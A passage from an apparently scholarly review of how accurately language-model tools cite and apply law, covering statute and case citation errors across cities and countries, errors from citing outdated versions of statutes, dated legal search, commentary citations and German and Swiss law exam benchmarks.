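One test problem closely resembles the Sacramento lawyer's case. A tenant in Los Angeles has waited 45 days for the return of a deposit. The model correctly gave the 21-day deadline but cited section 1950.5(g)(1) of the Civil Code instead of (h)(1). The lawyers counted this as a minor error. The citation probably came from an older version of the statute, since the deadline was in (g)(1) for years before the legislature re-lettered the section.

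In one major error from Sydney, the model was asked what happens to a criminal case if the defendant flees. It gave a plausible citation, section 176(1) of a New South Wales act on the administration of sentences, and summarised it as a power to issue an arrest warrant. The section actually lets an offender ask the Supreme Court for a direction when the parole authority has acted on false information.

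| | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with any error | 45% | 55% | 61% |
| Answers with a major error | 24% | 37% | 46% |
| Different laws cited | 37 | 78 | 62 |
| Share of references to the four most-cited laws | 57% | 25% | 39% |

The three cities share a legal tradition and a language, and nearly all the references were to the same type of source. Neither legal tradition nor the difference between judgments and statutes can explain the 16-point gap between Los Angeles and Sydney.

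Curran and colleagues suggest training data as the cause. More people live in California than in New South Wales, so there are probably more web pages about Californian law. Population can't be the whole explanation, because England has more people than California but had worse results. California's law is also concentrated in a few large codes, and more than half of the Los Angeles references were to four of them. That fits the idea that models recall often-repeated texts more easily. But London's references were spread over more laws than Sydney's, and London had fewer errors, so concentration doesn't explain everything either.

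The best comparison is between two statutes in the Sydney answers. Answers that relied on the Fair Work Act, a federal statute that applies throughout Australia, contained an error in 39.4% of cases. The models mentioned the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in New South Wales, 32 times and made an error each time. The city, the models and the type of source were the same for both statutes, but the subject was different. Housing had the highest error rate of the four subjects across the whole study, so some of the gap may be due to the difficulty of tenancy law.

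The ten repetitions also provide evidence of guessing. The more often a model gave exactly the same answer, the less likely that answer was to contain an error (a rank correlation of −0.89), as would be expected if a model repeats memorized answers and guesses the rest.

Agreement between different models is less reassuring. Of the models that failed a given multiple-choice question in the Colombian test, 87% on average picked the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%.

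Together, the Colombian and three-city studies suggest that the difference between legal systems is rather small. The studies define errors differently, so their totals are not comparable, but in both, older and mid-range models very often got real legislation wrong and seldom invented whole laws.

### American case law since 2023

The best-known early figures on judgments come from "Large Legal Fictions", the 2024 study by Matthew Dahl and colleagues. Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024), the researchers' own summary, gives error rates of 69% to 88% for GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, each of which answered more than 200,000 queries about American cases. The published study also included GPT-4, which is why later papers such as *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) quote a range of 58% to 88%.

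These numbers come mostly from questions about real cases, such as who wrote an opinion or what the court had decided, though people sometimes read them as the share of cases that models make up. The models tested, which are now of historical interest only, erred at least 75% of the time on questions about a court's central ruling. They did worst on the Supreme Court's oldest and newest cases and best on those from the later 20th century. GPT-3.5 also credited Justice Joseph Story, a famous judge of the early 19th century, with far more opinions than he wrote. Models seem to default to a name that is common in their training data when they can't identify the author.

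### Whether invention is disappearing

Repeating one task on successive models gives a better idea of the trend, and Liu and colleagues did this with eight generations of ChatGPT, from late 2023 to late 2025. They collected real court filings that contained false citations, inferred prompts that might have produced them, and gave each model the same 92 drafting tasks. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database. A citation failed if the case did not exist or if its name and number belonged to different cases.

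The failure rate for invented judgments fell from about 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a GPT-4o release in mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase too large to be plausibly explained by sampling error.

The obscurity of the cases that newer models cite can't alone explain the later rise in failure rates. Newer models do cite more cases per document, and from a wider range. GPT-3.5 cited mostly landmark cases, half of which had more than 500 citations from other courts, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. Yet although GPT-4o cited the least-known cases, one of its releases had the lowest failure rate. This suggests that how a developer trains a model to answer or hold back matters as well as its training data.

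Demir cites this result to support the claims that the problem is not fading with newer models and that the strongest models continue to hallucinate. The trend up to late 2025 supports the first claim. The second goes too far, because Liu and colleagues chose the default models of the free version of ChatGPT. That was sensible for a study of court filings, since people without a lawyer are likely to use those models, but better ones were available even then.

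Demir's own experiment tests whether a model recognises what a real case held and whether it declines when no option is right. In a side test on 406 questions, Demir showed the models only the case citation, without the surrounding passage. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash still picked the correct holding out of five in 74.4% of the questions and GPT-4o-mini in 34.7%, compared with 20% expected from random guessing. Gemini has evidently memorised a lot of American case law. However, it also picked a wrong holding in 38% of the questions where the right one was missing, so greater knowledge did not stop it from guessing.

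The best models of 2026 have almost stopped inventing statutory provisions. In *NitiBench+*, Claude Fable 5.1 cited no non-existent Thai sections when answering from memory. The 6.57% figure for judgments may be out of date, because GPT-5.1 is about a year older. The drafting prompts also came from filings in which an AI tool had already made errors, so they may have been harder than average.

A fairer comparison would require repeating Liu and colleagues' drafting tasks with the newest models. Demir's result suggests that the rate for judgments would be well below 6.57%, but a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of what a model writes without a list of options.

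A model that no longer invents provisions can still choose the wrong ones. *NitiBench+* also compares the sections a model cites with those the court relied on, using an F1 score, which penalises both missing and superfluous sections. A perfect match scores 1, and the best model working from memory scored 0.60. Some of the mismatch is harmless, since an answer may cite a related section that the court didn't need. The rest consists of real sections that the model wrongly omitted or wrongly cited, which a check for non-existent provisions would not catch.

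## Citing law that was not in force

A tool can cite the right section of a statute and still give the wrong answer because it relied on the wrong version. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives the example of a German tenant who, on 20 February 2025, emails an objection to the termination of a lease. Until the end of 2024, section 574b of the Civil Code required a signed letter. Since 1 January 2025 an email has been enough, so the objection is valid, but a tool trained in 2024 would probably treat it as invalid.

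The current text of a law can also be the wrong one. In another of their examples, a police officer orders a blood sample from a drunk-driving suspect on 3 March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. Section 81a of the Code of Criminal Procedure has allowed this only since 24 August 2017, so the order was unlawful.

Both mistakes are version errors, in which the answer relies on a text that was not in force on the relevant date. For advice on a contract that a client will sign tomorrow, that date is tomorrow. In a dispute about past events, it is usually the date of the events, even if the legislature has since repealed the whole statute. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) mentions a guarantee from 2016 that comes before a Chinese court in 2023. China's Civil Code replaced the older statutes in 2021, but those statutes would normally still govern the guarantee.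 One case can also involve two dates, since courts usually apply the procedural rules in force at the hearing.

### Why citators catch overruled judgments more easily

In case law, the equivalent error is relying on an overruled judgment, as Lexis+ AI did with *Casey*. A citator catches this error more readily because the text of a judgment doesn't change, and a court that overrules it normally applies the new rule to past events as well. The lawyer therefore mainly needs to know whether the judgment is good law today, and the citator shows a red flag if it is not.

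An amended section keeps its number while its text changes. Article 219 of the French tax code set the standard rate of corporate tax at 33⅓% in 2018, 28% in 2020 and 25% from 2022, as Cymbler, Guez and Fabre note in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026). A citator can warn that the legislature has amended the article, but the average article in that code has had 5.7 versions, so the warning would appear on almost every article. It also doesn't tell the lawyer which version governs the dispute. For the Chinese guarantee, a flag on the repealed statute would steer the lawyer away from the right text.

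This argument is based on how citators work, not on measurements of their performance. *LLMs Overruled?*, a study summarised by Prior and colleagues, provides some evidence on language models without a citator. The models were much more accurate on modern cases than on nineteenth-century ones, and they did worse the more years lay between the overruled judgment and the one that overruled it.

### How much Thai law has changed

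The best figures on how often the version of a law matters come from a Thai project, *NitiBench+*. It compared the text of the sections cited in 156,650 decisions of four courts, some from as early as 1935, on the day of the decision and on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, at least one cited section had changed or disappeared.

| Court | Decisions | Cited law since amended | Cited law since repealed |
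|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 51,566 | 56.1% | 11.0% |
| Constitutional Court | 2,025 | 2.7% | 59.8% |
| Administrative Courts | 101,315 | 26.2% | 16.4% |
| Court of Appeal for Specialised Cases | 1,744 | 19.3% | 3.9% |

Even among cases from the 2010s, half cited a section that the legislature rewrote within five years. This affects anyone with an old dispute and anyone who reads an old judgment as a guide to today's law.

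The 50.7% figure overstates the danger, because a decision counts if even one provision it cites has changed, and many amendments don't alter the rule. The developers built a test from 1,670 of these cases. In 331 of the 759 test questions that involved amended law, only the law's wording had changed. If the same proportion held for all the decisions, about 35% would cite a repealed section or a changed rule. This estimate is rough because the developers deliberately picked harder cases for the test.

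### What the wrong text costs

To measure how much using the wrong version of the law lowers the quality of answers, the developers gave 13 open-weight models (which anyone can download) the questions together with the sections the court had relied on. Each model answered once with the text in force on the day of the decision and once with the current text. Three other language models marked the answers from 0 to 10, using the rubric of the Thai bar examination.

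| What happened to the law after the decision | Questions | Points lost with the current text |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 487 | 0.01 |
| Amended, wording only | 331 | 0.00 |
| Amended, rule changed | 428 | 0.45 |
| All amended law | 759 | 0.25 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 |

These losses are modest. On amended law, the models reached the court's verdict in 57.6% of answers with the current text and 59.2% with the right text, so most of the loss was in the reasoning. But the 13 models were not very good even with the right text, when the best scored only 5.75. The stronger models generally lost more, up to 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law. The leading commercial models, which were not tested, may lose even more.

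The figure for repealed law measures the slightly different effect of giving the models no provision instead of a misleading one, because current law has no text for a repealed section. Having any statute text added 0.8 to 2.4 points, so a loss of 0.79 for missing text is about what one would expect.

One case shows how an amendment can reverse an answer. A Thai woman with voluntary social insurance died without a spouse, children, living parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed the old-age lump sum from the Social Security Fund. A labour court allowed the claim on the ground that the money was part of the estate. In 2014 the Supreme Court disagreed, because section 77 quater of the Social Security Act listed the relatives who could receive the money, and siblings were not on the list. A later amendment added siblings for cases where none of the listed relatives exists. With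 the 1999 text, a model correctly answered that the sister gets nothing. With the 2015 text, the same model answered that she is first in line. (The appendix to the paper dates the two versions 2002 and 2023, but either way the sibling rule came after the decision.)

### Why checking section numbers doesn't help

Both answers about the sister rely on section 77 quater, which is the right section. Software that compares section numbers would pass both.

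Even a small amendment can change whom a law protects. Section 116 of Thailand's Bankruptcy Act once protected good-faith buyers from "the two preceding sections". The legislature changed this phrase to "Section 115", which removed the protection in cases under section 114.

On the questions where the rule had changed, the F1 score for matching the sections the court cited fell by only 0.04 with the current text. *NitiBench+* contrasts this with the 0.45-point loss in answer quality. That comparison is a bit unfair, because F1 runs from 0 to 1 and the quality score from 0 to 10, so both fell by about 4% of their range. A better argument against relying on F1 here is that a section number doesn't show which version of the section the model used. F1 probably fell because some models stopped citing a section once its new text no longer fitted the facts.

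A count of invented sections misses version errors for the same reason, since the old and new texts are both real. These are the results for models answering from memory:

| Model | Invented sections |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6,157 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 of 4,940 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 of 3,692 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3 of 3,995 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 4 of 4,489 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.2% |
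| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.2% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | 11.1% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 14.9% |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 23.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 44.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 53.0% |

A model at the top of this table could still rely on outdated text in many of its answers.

Most tests of legal AI can't detect when a tool cites law that was not in force. The developers looked at 53 tests from 19 jurisdictions and found only nine that fully recorded which version of a statute the reference answer used. Prior and colleagues gave every answer a separate mark for the version, so the developers' claim that none of the tests graded models on it is overstated.

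### Models that know the old law but apply the new one

Huang and colleagues collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half decided under the Civil Code and half under the statutes it replaced. They gave the models the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and asked them to name the applicable provisions from memory. The score is the number of provisions that both the model and the court named, in the right version, divided by the number that either named.

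Each of the nine models answered samples of 100 cases of each kind, repeated four times. All nine scored above 0.70 on Civil Code cases and below 0.25 on older-law cases. The last column here shows what happened when the instructions included a short reminder to consider when the events took place and whether the new law applies retroactively:

| Model | Civil Code cases | Older-law cases | Older-law cases with reminder |
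|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The models seem to apply the Civil Code without checking the dates, and the reminder makes some of them check. Lack of knowledge about the older law is not the main cause. When the researchers quoted a provision and asked whether it came from the Civil Code or an earlier statute, the models answered correctly 88% to 100% of the time. They also scored above 80% on 16 questions about which law applies under stated conditions.

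The even split between old and new cases is artificial. As courts resolve the older disputes, a model that always cites the Civil Code will be right more often. Newer models also do better, but they still score lower on older-law cases than on Civil Code cases. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score on older-law cases, 0.41, compared with 0.68 on Civil Code cases.

Models don't always prefer the newer law, though. *AGB-DE* (2024), a study of German consumer contracts, found that the now obsolete GPT-3.5 said sellers may not charge consumers for return shipping after the consumer withdraws from a purchase. That was the rule for purchases over 40 euros until 2014, but section 357 of the Civil Code now allows this charge. The researchers suspected that the training data contained more text about the old rule. Models may repeat whichever version their training data covered most, which would fit the exposure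 explanation. This is a guess, because neither study counted how often each version appeared there.

*Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) traced the citations in 78,361 published answers to legal questions and found that 36% of the answers cited at least one law no longer in force. Most of these answers cited a law that was in force when they were published, but about 10% cited one that had already expired or been repealed.

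### Searching by date

Prior and colleagues tested whether a dated search stops models from citing law that was not in force. They used Gemini 3 Pro to generate 697 questions from pairs of old and new German provisions, and two senior law students and a lawyer accepted 312 of them. Of these, 115 depended on amendments made after the tested models were trained, and 197 required an older version of the law.

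The models answered from memory, with ordinary web search, or with one of two dated searches. Both dated searches take the date from the question and discard every version of the statute that was not valid on that date. One then finds the relevant sections by similarity of meaning, and the other has the model choose them from the statute's table of contents. The figures below are the shares of answers that another language model marked as having a fully correct outcome. Its marks agreed well with a lawyer's. The rows on older law cover the 113 questions about a single provision.

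| Model | Questions | Memory | Web search | Dated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Recent amendments | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| GPT-5.1 | Recent amendments | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older law | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| GPT-5.2 | Older law | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Older law | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

The memory column is hard to interpret. Many questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model can be right by luck. GPT-5.1 got 40% of the outcomes right on recent amendments without giving a single fully correct explanation. The instructions could also have lowered scores, because they told the models to rely only on supplied texts and to decline if these were insufficient. In this setting the models had no supplied texts, and Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times.

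Web search did noticeably worse on questions about law from before late 2014 than on questions about later law, presumably because it mostly finds current text. The dated searches showed no significant gap between the two periods.

The remaining 84 questions each required several provisions. In one, an auditor's careless report from March 2020 costs a company 1.2 million euros. The company can recover only 1 million, because section 323 of the Commercial Code then capped liability at that amount. The cap is now 1.5 million. With a dated search, Opus 4.5 still got the outcome right on 74% to 79% of these questions.

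Cymbler and colleagues found a larger effect in French tax law. They tested eleven models on FiscalQA Pro, a set of 209 questions about amounts and rates at a given date. Average accuracy was 3.0% from memory, 2.7% with the current text of the right article, and 98.3% with a search over all versions of the articles.

The first two figures mean very little because the researchers kept only questions that every model had failed in four attempts, and dropped those where the current text still contained the answer. The 98.3% is real evidence that the method works, but the test was easy because the questions state the date and 84% of them also name the article. Two of the three researchers work at Talia, a Paris company, and the team has not released the search model it trained.

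A search by meaning can't reliably tell versions of an article apart, so the system finds the article first and then looks up the version by its dates. The collection holds 32,436 versions, including 94 of Article 81.

### What a dated index needs

A developer should store every version of every section with its start and end dates, and keep repealed statutes in the collection. The search should then filter by date before passing text to the model. A reminder in the prompt is less effective, since even the best Chinese results with one stayed near 0.5. In *NitiBench+*, searching the law in force at the relevant date instead of current law recovered 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law.

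Choosing the right date is harder than filtering laws by date. The French, German and Thai tests all supplied the date, but a real question may contain several dates or none. *NitiBench+* uses the date of the decision, but notes that courts sometimes apply a law that had been repealed by then because it was in force when the events happened.

Filtering by the date of the events may still miss applicable law. Huang and colleagues point out that China's Civil Code can apply to earlier events where the old law had a gap or where the new rule better protects the parties' rights. A filter set strictly to 2016 would hide those provisions. It seems safer for a tool to retrieve the version in force when the events occurred, the current version and the transitional rules, and to label each with its dates. If the user hasn't given the date of the events, the tool should ask for it.

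Past versions of statutes are easier to get in some countries than in others. The United Kingdom, Australia and Canada publish their statutes as they stood on past dates. France's official service, Légifrance, gives developers the complete history of each article, and Switzerland, Belgium and Luxembourg have comparable services. Cymbler and colleagues add Germany's Gesetze-im-Internet to this list, but Prior and colleagues found no official machine-readable archive of past German statutes and had to use buzer.de, a private website. The Thai collection has 394,943 dated texts, but its developers have not released it.

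### Whether codified systems are more exposed

Thailand, China, France and Germany are civil law countries, so these tests can't show whether results are any better in common law countries. Cymbler and colleagues call the problem structural to statutory search in civil law, but their explanation applies wherever a legislature changes a provision's text but keeps its number, as the US Congress often does with the tax code. The outdated subsection letter for California's deposit rule was probably a version error in a common law state, and most answers in that three-city test relied on legislation.

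*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) includes a small comparison between common law and civil law countries. Language models wrote statutory rules as computer functions, using either the current text or the text in force on the relevant date. The choice of version mattered less in Germany than in Korea or the United States, because the current German text still contained the past thresholds. If this result holds, how a legislature drafts amendments may matter more than whether the country has common law or civil law. The German result is weak, however, because the model seemed able to supply the thresholds without reading any law.

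Codified countries are probably more exposed to version errors in general private law. China replaced its statutes on contracts, property, torts and marriage on a single day, and France rewrote most of its contract law in 2016. Much of English contract law rests on judgments, so Parliament would have to codify it before a change could produce as many version errors at once. There is little reason to expect a difference in tax, employment, social security and housing, where common law and civil law systems both rely on legislation that changes often. Questions about the US tax code or British employment law as of a specific date would be a fair test of this.

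## Scholarly commentary and judgments that do not bind

An answer can cite the right article in the right version and still fail to resolve the question, because some articles give almost no specific rule. Section 242 of the German Civil Code requires debtors to perform as good faith and customary practice demand. A tenant in Munich might underpay the rent by 50 euros a month for two and a half years without any complaint from the landlord, who then sues for the difference. The three-year limitation period would not have run out, and section 242 does not mention delay.

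German courts have nevertheless derived from it a rule on delay called forfeiture (*Verwirkung*). Creditors lose a right if they have left it unused for a long time and their conduct led the debtor to rely on it staying unused. The BGH restated this two-part test in a 2016 judgment on a consumer loan (XI ZR 564/15). Silence alone is usually not enough, so the tenant needs something more, such as a letter in which the landlord treated the account as settled.

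A German lawyer would normally look up the arguments on a disputed legal question in a commentary. *Generating Legal Commentaries from Case Databases via Retrieval, Clustering, and Generation* (Prior, Wais and Grabmair, 2026) gives the example of section 823 of the German Civil Code, on liability for injury, where a judge may want the arguments on whether the shock of witnessing a traumatic event counts as damage to "health". Lawyers summarise the state of such a debate as the prevailing opinion (*herrschende Meinung*) or as settled case law (*ständige Rechtsprechung*).

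Many provisions of the German Civil Code have little case law from the Federal Court of Justice (BGH). Prior and colleagues downloaded all 4,555 publicly available BGH decisions that cite the code. Section 242 appears in 357 of them, but half of the code's provisions appear in three or fewer. For those provisions, a lawyer depends heavily on lower courts and on scholars, who also write about problems that no court has decided yet.

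### Errors about who holds which view

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) reprints a University of Zurich exam question that shows what can go wrong. A and B live in Switzerland, and C lives in France. A clause in their contract sends disputes either to arbitration in Switzerland or to the French courts, and B wants to start an arbitration against A. The question is whether the Swiss Private International Law Act governs the validity of the clause.

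In the model answer, the professor notes that, on the majority view, the clause may be invalid because it names a country rather than a specific place, citing a treatise by Poudret and Besson. The professor then follows a judgment of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, 4P.54/2002, under which only the homes of the parties to the proceedings count. A and B both live in Switzerland, so the Act does not apply. The professor marks this last point as disputed.

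An AI tool could get the statute right here and still make four kinds of error:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| A minority opinion presented as prevailing | "Most scholars consider the clause valid" |
| A view credited to the wrong author | The majority view, with a citation to a treatise that rejects it |
| An invented docket number | 4P.45/2002 |
| One judgment presented as settled case law | 4P.54/2002, without the word "disputed" |

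The docket number is the easiest to check, whereas finding a view credited to the wrong author requires opening the right edition of the book. Commentaries change authors and even names. The standard one-volume commentary on the German Civil Code was called *Palandt* until 2021 and is now *Grüneberg*, so there is no 2025 edition of *Palandt*. The Cologne bar association, RAK Köln (2026), lists non-existent literature references alongside invented judgments as typical AI errors.

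Errors about prevailing opinion are harder to check because a reader has to compare several commentaries, which may disagree about which opinion prevails. For settled case law, a project on German traffic law in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) used a fixed threshold. Its legal experts recognised an unwritten rule if two courts, or one court of the highest rank, had stated it. Software could apply that threshold, but it would treat 4P.54/2002 as sufficient on its own and miss the dispute.

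The Zurich model answer relies on a judgment that no longer states the law on this point. Since 2021, whether the Act applies has depended on the homes of the parties to the arbitration agreement, which include C in France. The AI answer that Fan and colleagues print with the question concluded that the Act does apply. That conclusion, though not the reasoning behind it, would be easier to defend today. The answer cited the wrong article and received 0.2 out of 1.

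### Whether an invented judgment does less harm

Corbo's argument that invented judgments matter more in common law countries has some force. Prior and colleagues point out that, in theory, an argument in a BGH judgment carries no more weight than the same argument from a lower court or a scholar. If the Munich tenant's lawyer cites an invented BGH judgment for the two-part test, the judge can still apply the test because it is correct. A common law judge who discards an invented precedent may have no rule left to apply.

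However, German courts usually follow the BGH, so a lawyer who believes an invented judgment is real will misjudge the case about as badly as an American lawyer would. Section 242 also gives the lawyer little else to rely on, so if a tool invents a judgment in which two years of silence were enough, the tenant's whole defence may rest on it. Much legal advice also never reaches a judge who could correct it.

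The procedural consequences of citing invented judgments also do not depend on whether judgments bind. On 30 September 2026 Germany's Federal Labour Court rejected a complaint as inadmissible because the lawyer's filing contained judgments that an AI tool had invented. According to Albrecht (2026), in *BAG*, the court held that such a filing did not meet the requirement of representation by a lawyer. The BGH has similarly warned about AI text in grounds of appeal, the German Federal Bar (BRAK) reports in *BGH warnt Anwälte vor blinder Übernahme aus KI-Texten*.

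The lack of binding force seems to reduce the harm from false citations mainly where the code answers the question by itself. That depends more on the question than on the country. For example, a false citation next to California's 21-day deadline for returning deposits would also do little harm, because the deadline is in the statute.

### What courts publish

An invented judgment is harder to detect where courts publish few real ones. In Germany, the Federal Constitutional Court and the BGH publish most of their decisions, while judges in other German courts decide case by case whether to publish. The legal scholar Hanjo Hamann puts the published share of German decisions at 0.25% in 1971 and 0.53% in 2017. Keuchen (2025), in *Veröffentlichung von (automatisch) anonymisierten Gerichtsentscheidungen*, gives an average of 2.3%, presumably for different courts or years. At either rate, a failed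 search for a Munich Local Court decision is weak evidence that the decision was invented. A lawyer can ask the court for a copy, but that takes time.

France published even less until recently. *Online publication of court records* (2020) reports that French courts made 3.9 million decisions a year, of which fewer than 15,000, or under 0.4%, were accessible to the public. *La transformation numérique de la justice* (2025) puts the share at 0.3% for the ordinary courts and 9% for the administrative courts just before the country's open-data programme, which has been releasing decisions in stages. It also says that for nearly two centuries the highest courts chose which decisions lawyers would see, and private publishers distributed them. Britain and the United States have had free online collections for more than thirty years. In the Netherlands, about 5% of decisions were accessible to the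 public, according to *Investigating sentence severity with judicial open data* (2021).

LDA Brandenburg, the state's data protection authority, suspects in a report that the cost of anonymisation is holding back German publication, which would be one reason for the low numbers. Anonymisation also requires judgement. *Automatic Anonymization of Swiss Federal Supreme Court Rulings* (2023) explains that "Zurich" must be removed from a ruling when it is part of an insurance company's name, but can stay when it means the city. The Swiss court handles about 7,000 cases a year and publishes its rulings, using both experts and software to anonymise them.

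If models learn citations through repetition, low publication rates could make judgments riskier for them to cite in these countries. The effect is probably smaller than the percentages suggest, because most unpublished decisions are routine and lawyers mainly cite the top courts. Olaf Meyer argues in beck-aktuell's *Öffentlicher Zugang zu Gerichtsurteilen* (2026) that publishing every German judgment would not give AI its breakthrough, because volume does not always determine value. That may well be right, although beck-aktuell belongs to C.H. Beck, which sells access to selected and edited judgments.

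### What sits behind a subscription

Commentaries are even less accessible. Publishers sell them as books and through databases, so a general chatbot's information about the prevailing opinion probably comes second-hand, from judgments, free journals and law firms' websites.

The publishers are building their own tools. C.H. Beck announced in September 2026 that it was becoming the majority owner of the legal AI company Noxtua and investing more than 100 million euros, according to beck-aktuell's *In eigener Sache* (2026). On its own website, Beck-Noxtua describes Beck's database, beck-online, as the tool's exclusive data foundation, to which it has added official EU law. The tool currently searches:

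- more than 360 commentaries
- over 200 handbooks
- around 130 specialist journals
- 1.4 million full-text decisions, plus 1.3 million headnotes and case references

This is far more commentary than any free source offers, but it covers only one publisher's catalogue and does not yet include all of beck-online. *Staudinger*, the largest commentary on the Civil Code, comes from a competitor. Commentaries cite each other, so the tool will often find a rival commentary's opinion reported in a Beck book. Even so, "prevailing opinion" in its answers is not a count of all the literature.

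A second limitation is that the tool's links to its sources open only if the user's subscription includes that part of the database. A lawyer with a more limited subscription can therefore receive a citation to a commentary and have no way to check whether the commentary supports the answer.

### German and Swiss law exams

Two large exam benchmarks test how well models reason with this material. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 596 German exam cases, 581 from a student law journal and 15 newly written. The models worked without search. For each case, they had to name the relevant rule, define its elements, apply them to the facts and reach a result. They also had to answer 531 short questions on core legal principles with a yes or no and give reasons.

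| | Passed, journal cases | Passed, new cases | Right yes/no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 93% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 100% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 93% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45% | 67% | 73% |
| Llama 4 | 4% | 20% | 77% |
| People without AI | | 52% | |
| People with AI | | 88% | |

The human participants, mostly law students, had two hours per case and could use legal databases and literature. Llama 4 answered 77% of the short questions correctly but passed almost none of the journal cases, so a correct yes-or-no answer is weak evidence of legal reasoning.

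The pass rates are approximate. GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers, and its marks matched human graders' marks better on human-written answers than on AI-written ones. The human graders' own highest and lowest marks for the same answer differed by an average of 24 points out of 100.

The weaker, open-weight models argued from the wrong rules in 11% of their answers to the journal cases, compared with 3% for the leading models. The leading models' typical fault was writing long answers that lacked depth. About 20% of their answers exceeded 2,000 words but earned at most half marks for applying the rules to the facts and for depth on the main problems.

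Nagl and colleagues grade the handling of scholarly disputes only as part of a 15-point item that also covers definitions and statutes. The grader sees the case, the reference solution and the answer, and may not consult anything else. An answer that credits a view to the wrong commentator would therefore lose points only if the reference solution happened to reveal the error. The grader also accepts any defensible alternative solution, so a well-argued minority opinion can earn full marks. This is fair in an exam, but a client needs to know that it is a minority opinion, because the court will probably not follow it.

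*LEXam* draws on 340 Zurich law exams and covers Swiss, European and international law. GPT-5 had the highest score on the open questions, 70.2 out of 100. The models scored lower on Swiss law than on international law, and lower in German than in English. With 32 answer options, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 49.6% of the English multiple-choice questions right and 27.6% of the German ones. These gaps fit the exposure explanation, since there is less text about Swiss law. However, the German questions were not translations of the English ones and may have been harder.

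The grading instructions for *LEXam* require answers to cite statutes precisely but let them omit citations to books or law reviews, so a model could leave out Poudret and Besson without penalty. Fan and colleagues mention that invented laws and court decisions were a particularly common problem in the answers their legal experts read, but did not count the inventions.

### Few tests of citations to commentary

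Hardly any study checks citations to commentary, and there seems to be no published error rate for them. Manrique and colleagues counted only numbered norms in Colombia. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* counted errors only in precedents and laws, and found far more in precedents. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) tests whether citations in Chinese research reports exist, are faithful to the source and apply to the case, but its example of an invented source is a regulation rather than commentary.

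The closest experiment is by Prior and colleagues, who had AI write the commentary. Their system split the BGH judgments into paragraphs, summarised them and grouped them by topic. Four OpenAI models then turned the groups into commentaries on four sections of the code, including section 242. A reviewer with legal training, who did not know which model had written which text, scored how well the citations supported the statements. The models averaged between 3.25 and 3.75 out of 5, which is mediocre, though the scores come from one person reading 16 texts, and the texts cited judgments, not scholarship.

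None of the 16 commentaries weighed conflicting opinions against each other, although lawyers often consult commentaries for this. The researchers attribute this to their limited access to Germany's commercial databases, which left the models with only judgments as sources. A research tool that searches only free sources will probably have the same limitation.

A proper test would require lawyers to open each cited commentary, check the author, edition and opinion, and then see whether rival commentaries also call that opinion prevailing. The publishers could do this most easily because they already have the texts.

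## What changes when a tool is given the statute text

Unlike commentaries, statutes are mostly free and public, so a developer can give a tool nearly all of them. A tool given the text of an article no longer has to recall the article's number or wording. It can still give a wrong answer, and two recent tests, one from Luxembourg and one from Passau in Germany, help show why.

### Search, reading and application

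Suppose the Munich tenant returned the keys in January and the landlord first claims for the damaged floor in September. The six months under section 548 have run out, but section 215 still allows a set-off against the deposit if the claim had not expired when set-off first became possible. A tool can get this wrong in three ways:

- The search finds section 548 but misses section 215, so the answer says the landlord is too late.
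- The search finds both sections, but the model ignores section 215 or misreads it, for example by dropping the condition.
- The model states both rules correctly but applies them wrongly, for example by counting the six months from the end of the lease when the tenant had returned the keys earlier.

In *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) classify errors in steps. If the retrieved passages do not support the answer, they call it a hallucination. If the passages support the answer but it is wrong, they classify it as a search error when the search missed the right passage, and otherwise as a reasoning error. This scheme puts misreading and misapplication in one class. It also counts an answer as a hallucination when the model made up a rule because the search had missed the relevant text, although Butler and Butler think search failures trigger many hallucinations.

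A more direct method is to repeat the questions in an "oracle" condition, where researchers give the model the provisions that the reference solution relies on. The errors that disappear came from the search and the rest came from the model. A reader can then sort the remaining errors into misreading and misapplication by checking whether the answer states the supplied rule correctly. No real tool can work this way, because someone has to know the right provisions in advance. The list of provisions also hints at which issues matter.

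When a model isn't given the correct provision, error counts tend to overrepresent the earliest failures, because a model that starts from the wrong provision can't go on to misapply the right one. In *LEGO* (2026), a study of reasoning from statutory provisions, 36.7% of the errors were a wrong choice of provision and only 3.5% were a misapplication to the facts.

### Why a search misses provisions

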